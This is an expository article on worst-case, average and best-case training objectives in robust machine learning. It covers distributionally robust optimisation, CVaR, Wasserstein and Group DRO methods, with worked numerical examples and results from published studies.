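# Worst-case, average and best-case objectives in robust learning under distribution shift and label noise

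## Three ways to train when the data distribution is uncertain

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The goal is for the model to do well on new inputs, but wrong labels and differences between the new inputs and the training inputs often make this harder. Robust learning methods train models to perform well despite these problems. Many of them consider a set of data distributions, any of which might be the true one, instead of assuming that the training set represents the true distribution exactly.

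The trainer then has to choose a stance towards that set of distributions. A pessimistic trainer fits the model to the distribution on which it does worst. A neutral trainer picks a single distribution and minimises the ordinary average loss under it. An optimistic trainer fits the model to the distribution on which it does best, which is a standard way of ignoring bad data. The choice matters because pessimism increases the weight of examples that the model fits badly, while optimism reduces it, sometimes to zero.

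### What ordinary training minimises

A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $h(x)$ of a model $h$ is when the right answer is $y$. With squared loss, for instance, it is $(h(x)-y)^2$. The risk of a model under a data distribution $P$ is its expected loss on examples from that distribution:

$$R(h;P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

A trainer who knew the clean distribution $P^*$ behind the data would minimise $R(h;P^*)$. Nobody does, so the usual stand-in is the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples and none on anything else. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the smallest risk under it:

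$$\min_h \; R(h;P_n) = \min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples, giving each example equal weight however large its loss. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) point out in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that operations researchers call this procedure sample average approximation.

### Why training data mislead

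Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the path from the world to the finished model as a chain:

$$P^* \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}} P_{\text{train}} \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}} P_n \xrightarrow{\text{shift}} P_{\text{test}}.$$

Contamination changes the clean distribution $P^*$ into the one that generates the training data, and the trainer has only a finite sample from this contaminated distribution. The model is then tested on a distribution that may differ from $P^*$ for reasons unrelated to contamination or sampling.

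A reward model can have all of these problems at once. It learns from people's judgments of which of two language model answers is better. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models as its motivating case. Annotators cover only a small part of the possible prompts, so there are too few examples. They apply different criteria, and the same annotator may be inconsistent from one day to the next, which contaminates the labels. Users later write prompts whose topics, style and language differ from what the annotators saw, which is a distribution shift.

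Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate these problems by which distributions coincide. If $P_{\text{train}} = P^* = P_{\text{test}}$, the only gap is between $P_n$ and $P^*$, and the problem is overfitting. If the training data are clean but $P_{\text{test}} \neq P^*$, the problem is distribution shift. If the model will be used on data from $P^*$ but the training data come from some other $P_{\text{train}}$, the problem is contamination. (Label noise is contamination that changes only the labels.) Contamination happens before training, while the other two take effect after it, and Blanchet and colleagues base an argument for choosing the stance on this difference.

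More data reduces only the overfitting. For a fixed model with bounded loss, the gap between average loss on the sample and true risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many examples roughly halve it. If the examples come from the wrong distribution, adding more only makes the estimate of that distribution more precise.

Bennouna and Van Parys instead distinguish three sources of error: sampling error, noise and misspecification. Noise is a small, bounded error in any or all of the measurements, while misspecification means that a small fraction of the examples is wholly corrupt. They do not list a shift after training as a separate source. Their division shows that "contamination" covers two different situations, since an example with a small error still carries information about the truth, but a wholly corrupt one may carry none. A method that protects against one may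 not protect against the other.

### An ambiguity set and three objectives

To reason about what the data might have looked like, or might come to look like, the trainer first chooses a reference distribution $P_{\text{ref}}$. Often this is just $P_n$. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution within some distance of it:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : \Delta(Q, P_{\text{ref}}) \le \rho\,\}.$$

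Here $\Delta$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest deviation the trainer considers plausible. The choice of $\Delta$ determines which kinds of deviation are allowed. A ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, typically contains only reweighted versions of the existing examples. A ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, also allows the examples themselves to change. If every data point shifts slightly, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is small, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite.

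With the set in place, the stances become three objectives:

$$\text{pessimistic:}\quad \min_h \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R(h;Q)$$

$$\text{neutral:}\quad \min_h \; R(h;Q_0) \quad\text{for one fixed } Q_0\in\mathcal{U}$$

$$\text{optimistic:}\quad \min_h \; \inf_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R(h;Q)$$

The supremum is the largest expected loss over the set (or the limit the losses approach, if none is largest), and the infimum is the smallest. The pessimistic objective is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and the optimistic one distributionally favourable optimisation (DFO). For any model, the optimistic value is at most the neutral one, which is at most the pessimistic one. If the reference is $P_n$ and the radius shrinks to zero, only $P_n$ remains in the set and all three objectives reduce to ERM.

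It may seem odd that the neutral objective contains a single distribution when the trainer is unsure which one is right. But suppose the trainer spreads belief over the whole set, with a probability $\pi(Q)$ for each member, and averages the risks. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so

$$\int R(h;Q)\,d\pi(Q) = R(h;\bar Q), \qquad \bar Q = \int Q\,d\pi(Q),$$

and the average over many distributions is simply the risk under their mixture. So averaging always comes down to one fixed distribution. Under the other two objectives the $Q$ that counts depends on the model, and it can change at every step of training.

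Hanselle and colleagues also count as neutral several popular techniques that replace $P_n$ with an altered distribution and then train on it as usual. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each example over its neighbourhood, for instance by adding random noise to the input. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the recorded label to the alternatives. Hanselle and colleagues also build a training pipeline that allows a different stance for each part of the data problem.

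### Five numbers

The stances lead to different answers even in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose we estimate a single number $\theta$ from the five records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, using squared loss.

ERM minimises $\frac{1}{5}\left[4\theta^2 + (10-\theta)^2\right]$, and the answer is the mean, 2.

For the optimistic estimate, let the ambiguity set contain every distribution that results from deleting one record, a fifth of the data, and weighting the other four equally. Deleting the record that fits worst gives the smallest loss. Deleting the 10 leaves four zeros, which $\theta = 0$ fits perfectly, so the optimistic estimate is 0. Deleting a 0 instead would leave a mean of 2.5 and an average loss of 18.75.

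The pessimistic estimate allows every reweighting of the records. If the 10 gets weight $p$, the expected loss is $p(10-\theta)^2 + (1-p)\theta^2$. This is linear in $p$, so the loss is largest when all the weight is on the 10 or all of it is on the zeros. The trainer therefore minimises the larger of $\theta^2$ and $(10-\theta)^2$. These are equal at $\theta = 5$, and moving $\theta$ in either direction increases one of them, so the pessimistic estimate is 5.

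| Estimate | Loss on each 0 | Loss on the 10 | Average over the five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimistic) | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 (ERM) | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 (pessimistic) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Which estimate is right depends on what the 10 represents. Suppose it is a recording error and the true value was 0 like the others. Then the correct estimate is 0. The error pulls the ERM estimate to 2, and the worst-case estimate is even further off.

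Now suppose that the record is correct and represents a small group, say the one household in five that needs ten units of something the others don't need at all. The optimist discards this group and misses its need by all ten units. The estimate 5 misses every household's need by five units, but it raises the average loss from 16 to 25 and leaves four households in five worse off than under ERM. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the trainer cares about the worst-off group for its own sake, and on how far the group's share might grow. At a share of $p$, ERM's estimate of 2 has an expected loss of $4 + 60p$, while the estimate 5 always has a loss of 25. ERM therefore has the lower expected loss unless the group's share grows from 20% to 35% or more.

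Nothing in the five numbers themselves tells the trainer which story is true.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the optimist and the pessimist used different ambiguity sets. If the pessimist may also delete only one record, the worst deletion removes a 0, the best-fitting record, and the estimate is 2.5. This procedure minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a given fraction of worst-fitting examples, here four fifths. Li and colleagues remark that in this sense CVaR training is the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data. With these five records, CVaR training drops a record with the smallest loss, while robust estimation drops the one with the largest.

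The size of the set also matters a good deal. If the pessimist caps the weight of any single record at $c$, the estimate is $10c$ for caps between one fifth and one half, and 5 for larger caps. As the set grows, the optimist runs into problems sooner. Over all reweightings, estimates of 0 and 10 both achieve zero loss, 10 by ignoring four of the five records, so the objective does not favor either one.

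Worst-case training can also fail. Suppose the ambiguity set allows a fifth of the probability to sit on any number, including unobserved ones. The worst-case squared loss is then infinite for every $\theta$, so all estimates tie. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that arbitrary contamination inside an ambiguity set can make the DRO objective vacuous unless the trainer adds strong assumptions about how large the loss or the data can get.

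### Older roots in decision theory

Statisticians and economists had developed versions of these approaches by the early 1950s. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, described a statician who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some class $\Omega$. If the statistician has prior probabilities over that class, it is natural to minimise the average risk. Often no such priors are available, and Wald then thought it reasonable to minimise the maximum risk. (In terms of payoffs, the same rule maximises the minimum and is called maximin.) DRO follows this rule too, but Wald's class is given as part of the problem, whereas a DRO trainer usually constructs the set around the data.

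Wald also showed that, under mild conditions, the pessimist's minimax solution is the best average-case solution for one particular prior, called the least favourable prior. In the example, a prior that assigns probability $p$ to the 10 leads to the estimate $10p$ and a loss of $100p(1-p)$. This loss is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the estimate is 5, the same as the pessimist's.

Someone without a prior could also treat all possibilities as equally likely, under the principle of insufficient reason, but the answer depends on how one counts them. Equal weight on the five records gives 2, while equal weight on the two distinct values gives 5.

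Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared the Nobel prize, proposed a compromise in 1951. In the form that *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives, an option $a$ gets the score

$$H^\alpha(a) = \alpha \max_w a(w) + (1-\alpha)\min_w a(w),$$

where $a(w)$ is the utility of the option in state $w$ and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the best case. For a trainer who minimises loss, this becomes $\alpha$ times the infimum plus $1-\alpha$ times the supremum.

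Hurwicz was apparently less attached to this formula than to the wider class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases, which he derived from axioms. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) contains a simplified proof. Preferences must be consistent (reflexive and transitive), they must respect dominance in a weak sense, and it must not matter which state carries which utility. The fourth axiom says that if each option has the same utility in two states, merging those states must not change the preference. Equal weighting violates this axiom, since merging the four zeros into one changes its answer. Anyone who accepts all four axioms has to be indifferent between options with the same best and worst cases, regardless of the outcomes in between. This is a strong conclusion from mild-looking axioms, which become inconsistent if one also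 insists that an option at least as good everywhere and better somewhere is strictly better.

On the five records, a Hurwicz trainer with $\alpha = 0.8$ scores 2 and 8 equally over all reweightings, because the rule ignores that 0 occurred four times and 10 only once. An ambiguity set of modest radius around $P_n$ restores that information, since every distribution in it roughly preserves the proportions in the data.

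## The case for the worst case

A trainer has to settle on a model before seeing the data that users will feed into it. The argument for DRO is that an upper bound is then worth more than an average. For any model $h$,

$$R(h;P_{\text{test}}) \;\le\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R(h;Q) \qquad\text{whenever } P_{\text{test}}\in\mathcal{U}.$$

DRO minimises the right-hand side. If training brings it down to 0.3, the expected loss is at most 0.3 under every distribution in the set, and the trainer doesn't have to say which of them is likely. ERM gives no such guarantee, because a model with a low average loss can still do very badly on a tenth of the data, and that tenth may become half. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives the example of speech recognition systems, which are inaccurate for people with minority accents despite good average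 accuracy.

Worst-case objectives also have some support from psychology. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) connects DRO to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. In Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. But the fact that people choose this way is a weak reason to think they choose well.

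Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) give a stronger argument in *From Data to Decisions*, where they derive the worst-case objective rather than assume it. They considered every continuous way of predicting a decision's expected cost from the observed frequencies, and required that the probability of underestimating the true cost fall exponentially, at a chosen rate $r$, as the sample grows. Exactly one of the methods that meet this requirement gives the lowest predictions, and it predicts the worst-case expected cost over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $r$ around the data. For small $r$, this prediction exceeds the average cost by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the costs.

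So DRO follows from a one-sided attitude to error, which treats underestimates as disappointments to avoid and overestimates as tolerable but best kept small. Someone who dislikes both equally has no reason to accept this premise. The theorem also assumes finitely many possible outcomes and independent samples from the true distribution, so it covers sampling error but not distribution shift.

### Reweighting the examples

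The value of a worst-case guarantee depends on the ambiguity set. A divergence ball around $P_n$ contains only reweightings of the training examples, so we can picture the worst case as the choice of an adversary who picks the weights after seeing the model.

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and let the adversary change its weight from $1/n$ to $(1+z_i)/n$, where the $z_i$ sum to zero. For small changes the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i z_i^2$, and the expected loss rises by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\ell_i$. The adversary gains most by making $z_i$ proportional to how far $\ell_i$ lies above the mean, which gives

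$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R(h;Q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i)}.$$

A small divergence ball therefore adds a penalty on the spread of the losses. For the records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the estimate 2 gives losses with mean 16 and standard deviation 24, so a radius of 0.01 raises the objective by about 3.4. Blanchet and colleagues point out that DRO has a practical advantage because it keeps a convex problem convex, which penalising the variance directly may not do.

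CVaR limits the adversary in a different way, with a cap on each weight. To focus on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no example may get more than $1/(\alpha n)$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h) = \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

The adversary does best by putting the maximum weight on the examples with the highest losses until the weight runs out. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the result is the average loss of the worst $\alpha n$ examples.

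Sorting the losses at every training step is awkward, but there is an equivalent form that avoids it. Take any threshold $\eta$. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta) \le \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+ \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+,$$

where $(a)_+$ means $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every $\eta$ thus gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. If $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, both inequalities become equalities, because the adversary puts full weight on everything above $\eta$ and none on anything below it. Hence

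$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h) = \inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

For the estimate 2 and $\alpha = 0.4$, the two worst records have losses of 64 and 4, which average 34. The dual with $\eta = 4$ also gives $4 + 2.5\times 12 = 34$. A trainer can minimise over the model and $\eta$ together by gradient descent, and examples with losses below $\eta$ contribute no gradient to the model.

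CVaR also bounds the average loss of groups that nobody has identified. Suppose a group makes up a share $\pi\ge\alpha$ of the training data. Its average loss is the weighted loss when each member has weight $1/(\pi n)$ and every other example has weight zero. The adversary is allowed to choose these weights because none exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$, so the group's average loss cannot exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. This holds for every such group at once, such as speakers of a dialect or users of an old phone. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the same reasoning to set $\alpha$ near the share of the smallest group of interest, though $\alpha$ is tuned in practice.

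The trouble is that the adversary may also pick sets of examples that are no group at all. Suppose that for every input the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and a model always predicts 0.9. With squared loss, its expected loss is 0.09 on every input. But $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 0.81, because the adversary picks out the tenth of the examples whose label happened to be 0. Minimising it would move all predictions to 0.5, even though no input is harder than any other. (Wrong labels cause the same kind of trouble.)

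In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) address this by letting the adversary choose only among inputs. They apply CVaR to the expected loss given the input, which in the example is 0.09 everywhere. This expected loss is hard to estimate when each input comes with a single label. They assume it varies smoothly between neighbouring inputs, and the convergence rate they prove gets much worse as the number of input dimensions grows. In their experiments, the method did better than this rate suggests.

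### Moving the examples

In a Wasserstein ball the adversary can move the examples themselves. Say that example $i$ moves by $z_i$, within a shared budget

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|z_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\rho.$$

For small moves, the loss on the example changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the data, $\nabla\ell_i$, times $z_i$. The adversary moves each example in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and spends more of the budget where the gradient is steep. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) gives the resulting expansion:

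$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R(h;Q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ell_i + \rho\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|\nabla\ell_i\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q} + o(\rho), \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ of the loss gradient is the largest first-order change in the loss that a move of length 1 can cause. Taking the worst case over a small Wasserstein ball therefore adds a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to the data. For $p=\infty$ the penalty is the average gradient norm, and for $p=1$ it is the largest gradient norm, because the adversary can then put all the allowed movement into the most sensitive example.

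The case $p=\infty$ also has an exact form. No example may move further than $\rho$, so there is no budget to share and the adversary attacks each example separately. If the labels stay fixed, the objective is

$$\min_h\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_{\|z\|\le\rho}\ell(h(x_i+z),y_i).$$

Adversarial training is a standard defence against tiny changes to an input that cause a classifier to mislabel it. At each step, the training algorithm searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the model on the perturbed example.

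For finite $p$ the attacks on different examples are linked, but only through a price. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) contains the formula for linear regression with coefficients $\beta$ and residuals $r_i$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\lambda\rho^p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sup_{t\ge 0}\big\{(|r_i|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2-\lambda t^p\big\}.$$

Here $t$ is how far the adversary moves an example, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving it. The squared loss grows like $t^2$, so if $p<2$ the increase in loss eventually exceeds the penalty for any $\lambda$, and the worst case is infinite for every model except $\beta=0$. Squared loss therefore requires $p\ge 2$.

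The five records show how different this pessimism is from reweighting. With $p=2$, the worst-case squared loss of an estimate is $(\sqrt{L}+\rho)^2$, where $L$ is its ordinary average loss, so the best estimate is the ordinary mean, 2, whatever the radius. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 only increases the worst-case loss at that estimate, from 16 to 25. Minimizing the worst-case loss over all reweightings of the records instead gives an estimate of 5.

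### Maximising over known groups

If the trainer knows which groups might become more common, the ambiguity set can contain only mixtures of those groups, in any proportions. Expected loss is linear in the proportions, so the worst mixture is a single group, and the objective is to minimise the highest group loss.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the algorithm that later work on Group DRO builds on. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and alternates between updating the weights and the model:

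1. Start with equal weights.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step on the example, with the usual step size multiplied by $q_g$.
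6. Return to step 2.

Small differences in loss compound over repeated updates. If two groups' losses stay at 2 and 0.5 and $\eta_q=0.01$, a hundred updates for each group bring the first group's weight to about 82%. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at each iteration, was unstable. They proved that for convex losses, the error of their version after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

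They tested Group DRO on three datasets, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common when it does. The table compares ERM, fixed weights that count all groups equally, and Group DRO.

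| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

In experiments on image and language models that are now very old, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. It needed strong regularisation or early stopping, because once a network fits every training example perfectly, no group has any training loss left to reduce.

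On two of the datasets, fixed weights achieved most of the benefit, which supports the neutral stance. For convex losses, the Group DRO model is always optimal under some fixed weighting, which is similar to Wald's least favourable prior. But finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem first, and for non-convex losses it may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a toy example with two data points in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

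Worst-group training can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Training with the resulting 64 groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for a comparable ERM model.

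A more serious requirement is that losses be comparable across groups. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that they are not comparable in multilingual speech recognition, where the usual training loss grows with the length of the recording. Group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best. If one group always has the highest loss, its weight keeps growing until the others get almost none.

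Bartelds and colleagues matched the total length of audio across batches and divided the loss in the exponent by $q_g+s$, where $s$ is a smoothing constant, so that groups with a large weight gain weight more slowly. The weights then settle at values where $q_g+s$ is proportional to the group's loss, instead of concentrating on one group. This objective is less extreme than the maximum, but it gave the best worst-case results. It beat both Group DRO and ordinary training on all five sets of languages, and reduced the error rate by up to 47.1% for the worst language and up to 32.9% on average.

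Group DRO also treats the examples in each group as representative of that group, which is risky when a group has only a few dozen. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines group DRO with Wasserstein robustness. The algorithm perturbs each example to increase its loss (minus a penalty for the distance moved), reweights the groups using the perturbed losses, and then updates the model.

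### When class proportions change

Classes can also serve as groups. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a self-driving car's camera may record far more pedestrians in one city than in another, though the pedestrians look alike in both. Label shift is unrelated to label noise, despite the similar name.

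If the trainer knows the new class proportions, or can estimate them from unlabelled data, reweighting the classes is enough. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) consider the case where neither is possible, or where one model has to serve many places. In their example, a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has an average error of about 24%, but its error on some classes is around 80%, so a shift towards those classes could more than triple the overall error.

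Protecting against every possible set of proportions means minimising the loss on the worst class. With a thousand classes this is very pessimistic, since nobody expects test data to come from only one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead allow class proportions $\pi$ within a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training frequencies. Their algorithm draws ordinary batches and weights each example by $\pi(y)$ divided by the training frequency of its class. After updating the network, it increases $\pi$ for classes with high loss, and if $\pi$ has left the ball, it pulls the proportions back towards the training frequencies. On ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-100, this improved considerably on the baselines under adversarially chosen test proportions. But that test is the most favourable to the method, which has less to gain under milder shifts.

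### Choosing the radius

All these guarantees hold only if the true distribution lies inside the set $\mathcal{U}$. The classical approach is to choose a radius large enough that $\mathcal{U}$ contains it with probability $1-\delta$, say 95%. With that probability, the DRO objective is an upper bound on the true risk of every model at once, including the one that training selects.

Such a covering guarantee requires independent examples from the distribution the model will be used on, and a ball that can contain that distribution. The usual Kullback–Leibler ball around $P_n$ cannot contain a continuous distribution, because its members put weight only on observed points. A Wasserstein ball can, but *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) stresses that in high dimensions the necessary radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$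 for $d$-dimensional data, and that this rate cannot be improved in general. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

Blanchet and colleagues describe a way round this. The ball only has to contain some distribution with the same optimal model as the true one. The budget, measured in squared distance, can then shrink like $1/n$ regardless of dimension. They also note that when there is no shift, the resulting estimator has the same large-sample variance as ERM, plus a bias of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so by mean squared error alone ERM is better in large samples.

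More data from the old distribution does little to help with shifts that happen after training, and Blanchet and colleagues accept that choosing the radius is then not purely a statistical problem. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, in which the trainer sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly the model's loss rises above it as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. In its analysis, DRO is preferable when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because the radius can be set to that size. Robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the size is sufficiently uncertain.

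Several recent papers set the radius from observed errors:

- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) judges a radius by whether the DRO objective really does bound the losses on held-out batches often enough. If no radius on the initial list passes, the procedure keeps doubling the largest one.
- *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a radius for each situation, aiming at a high quantile of the forecast error, with a penalty that stops the radius from inflating.
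- *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) takes a starting value from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set prediction ranges with a chosen coverage. This value comes without a guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

These methods represent the guarantee more accurately than choosing the radius with the lowest validation loss does. But they calibrate the radius to past conditions, so they can't certify it for a kind of shift that isn't in the data.

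### Is DRO too cautious?

The most common complaint about DRO is that it sacrifices performance to guard against distributions that will never occur. Defenders often reply that people already use DRO without knowing it. Take a linear model whose loss changes no faster than its residual, and let an adversary move the inputs but not the labels, within a Wasserstein ball of order 1. Blanchet and colleagues report that the worst-case loss is then exactly

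$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

This is ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients, an old remedy for overfitting. If the adversary's budget depends on the largest change to any single input feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso. For squared loss, a Wasserstein ball of order 2 gives the square-root lasso. The strength of the penalty, which practitioners usually tune by trial and error, is the radius of an ambiguity set.

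The exact equivalence depends on restrictive conditions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that for $p>1$, within a broad class of convex regression models, essentially only quantile regression yields such an additive penalty. The approximate version is much more general, and *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) treats Wasserstein DRO as a special case of explicit regularisation whenever the loss is smooth enough. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the approximation in practice, replacing the worst-case problem with a gradient penalty that takes little enough computation for training language models.

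This reply works only for small sets, though. DRO with a small radius is no more cautious than regularisation, but it also protects against little more than regularisation does. Few people would expect the lasso, for example, to make a model safe to use in another country. Protection against large shifts needs a large set, and the complaint is serious for large sets.

For large shifts, it is better to choose the shape of the set more carefully. Group DRO does this by allowing very large changes, but only in the proportions of known groups. In an investing example from Blanchet and colleagues, the adversary can make larger changes to an asset's returns if option prices imply that the market expects the asset to be volatile. *Designing Ambiguity Sets* uses a causal model of how the variables influence one another. Its structured sets avoid the $n^{-1/d}$ rate by using the independence of the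 underlying noise terms, but the reliability of the resulting bound depends on how accurate the causal model is.

Chen and colleagues address the infinite worst-case loss that arises when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future data can be anything. They use part of the data to find a bulk region that contains most of the clean distribution, and confine the adversary to it. The objective becomes $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the average loss in the region plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest loss there, and a separate assumption limits the contribution from outside. The guarantee on how much of the distribution the region contains depends on sample size. With 1,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence, the lowest bound their formula gives on the share left out is about 4.3%. In tests on inventory planning, house prices and the classification of online comments, their method did better on new data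 than classical DRO.

*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss function to determine the shape of the ambiguity set. Many sets contain the true distribution with the same probability, and the method searches for the one with the lowest worst-case loss. As far as coverage permits, the set becomes narrow in directions where a shift would greatly increase the loss and wide where it would do little harm. The method estimates coverage by resampling the training data, so it removes unnecessary caution about sampling error. Using it against a shift after training would be dangerous, because resampling can't show whether the distribution will shift in the directions that most increase the loss.

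## The case for the average

If the training data are clean and users' data will come from the same distribution, sampling error is the only problem left, and robust objectives can do little about it that ERM doesn't already do. Lam (2021) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* for a broad class of methods that add a parameter $\lambda$ to ERM, where $\lambda=0$ means plain ERM. This parameter can be the strength of a regularisation penalty, the radius of a Wasserstein ball, or the square root of the radius of a divergence ball.

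### Why robustness gains little without a shift

Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that training finds and $\theta^*$ for the best ones. In a large sample,

$$\hat\theta-\theta^* \approx \frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K,$$

where $Y$ is random sampling error with mean zero and $K$ is the direction in which the penalty or the adversary pulls the answer. Near $\theta^*$ the true risk rises quadratically, with some curvature matrix $H$, so the excess risk over the best model is roughly

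$$\frac{1}{2n}Y^\top HY+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt n}K^\top HY+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}K^\top HK.$$

The first term is the excess risk of ERM. The last term is never negative, so it can only add to the risk. The middle term can help or hurt in a particular sample, but $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely, so it averages to zero and makes the result more variable. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, both extra terms become negligible and the method matches ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the last term dominates and the method is worse. At exactly that rate, the method has extra bias and variability. To leading order, ERM therefore does at least as well on any increasing, convex measure of excess risk, such as its mean or its mean square.

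For example, the average of 100 measurements with standard deviation 1 has an expected squared error of 0.01. A method that biases the estimate by 0.1 doubles this error to 0.02, while a bias of 0.01 raises it to 0.0101.

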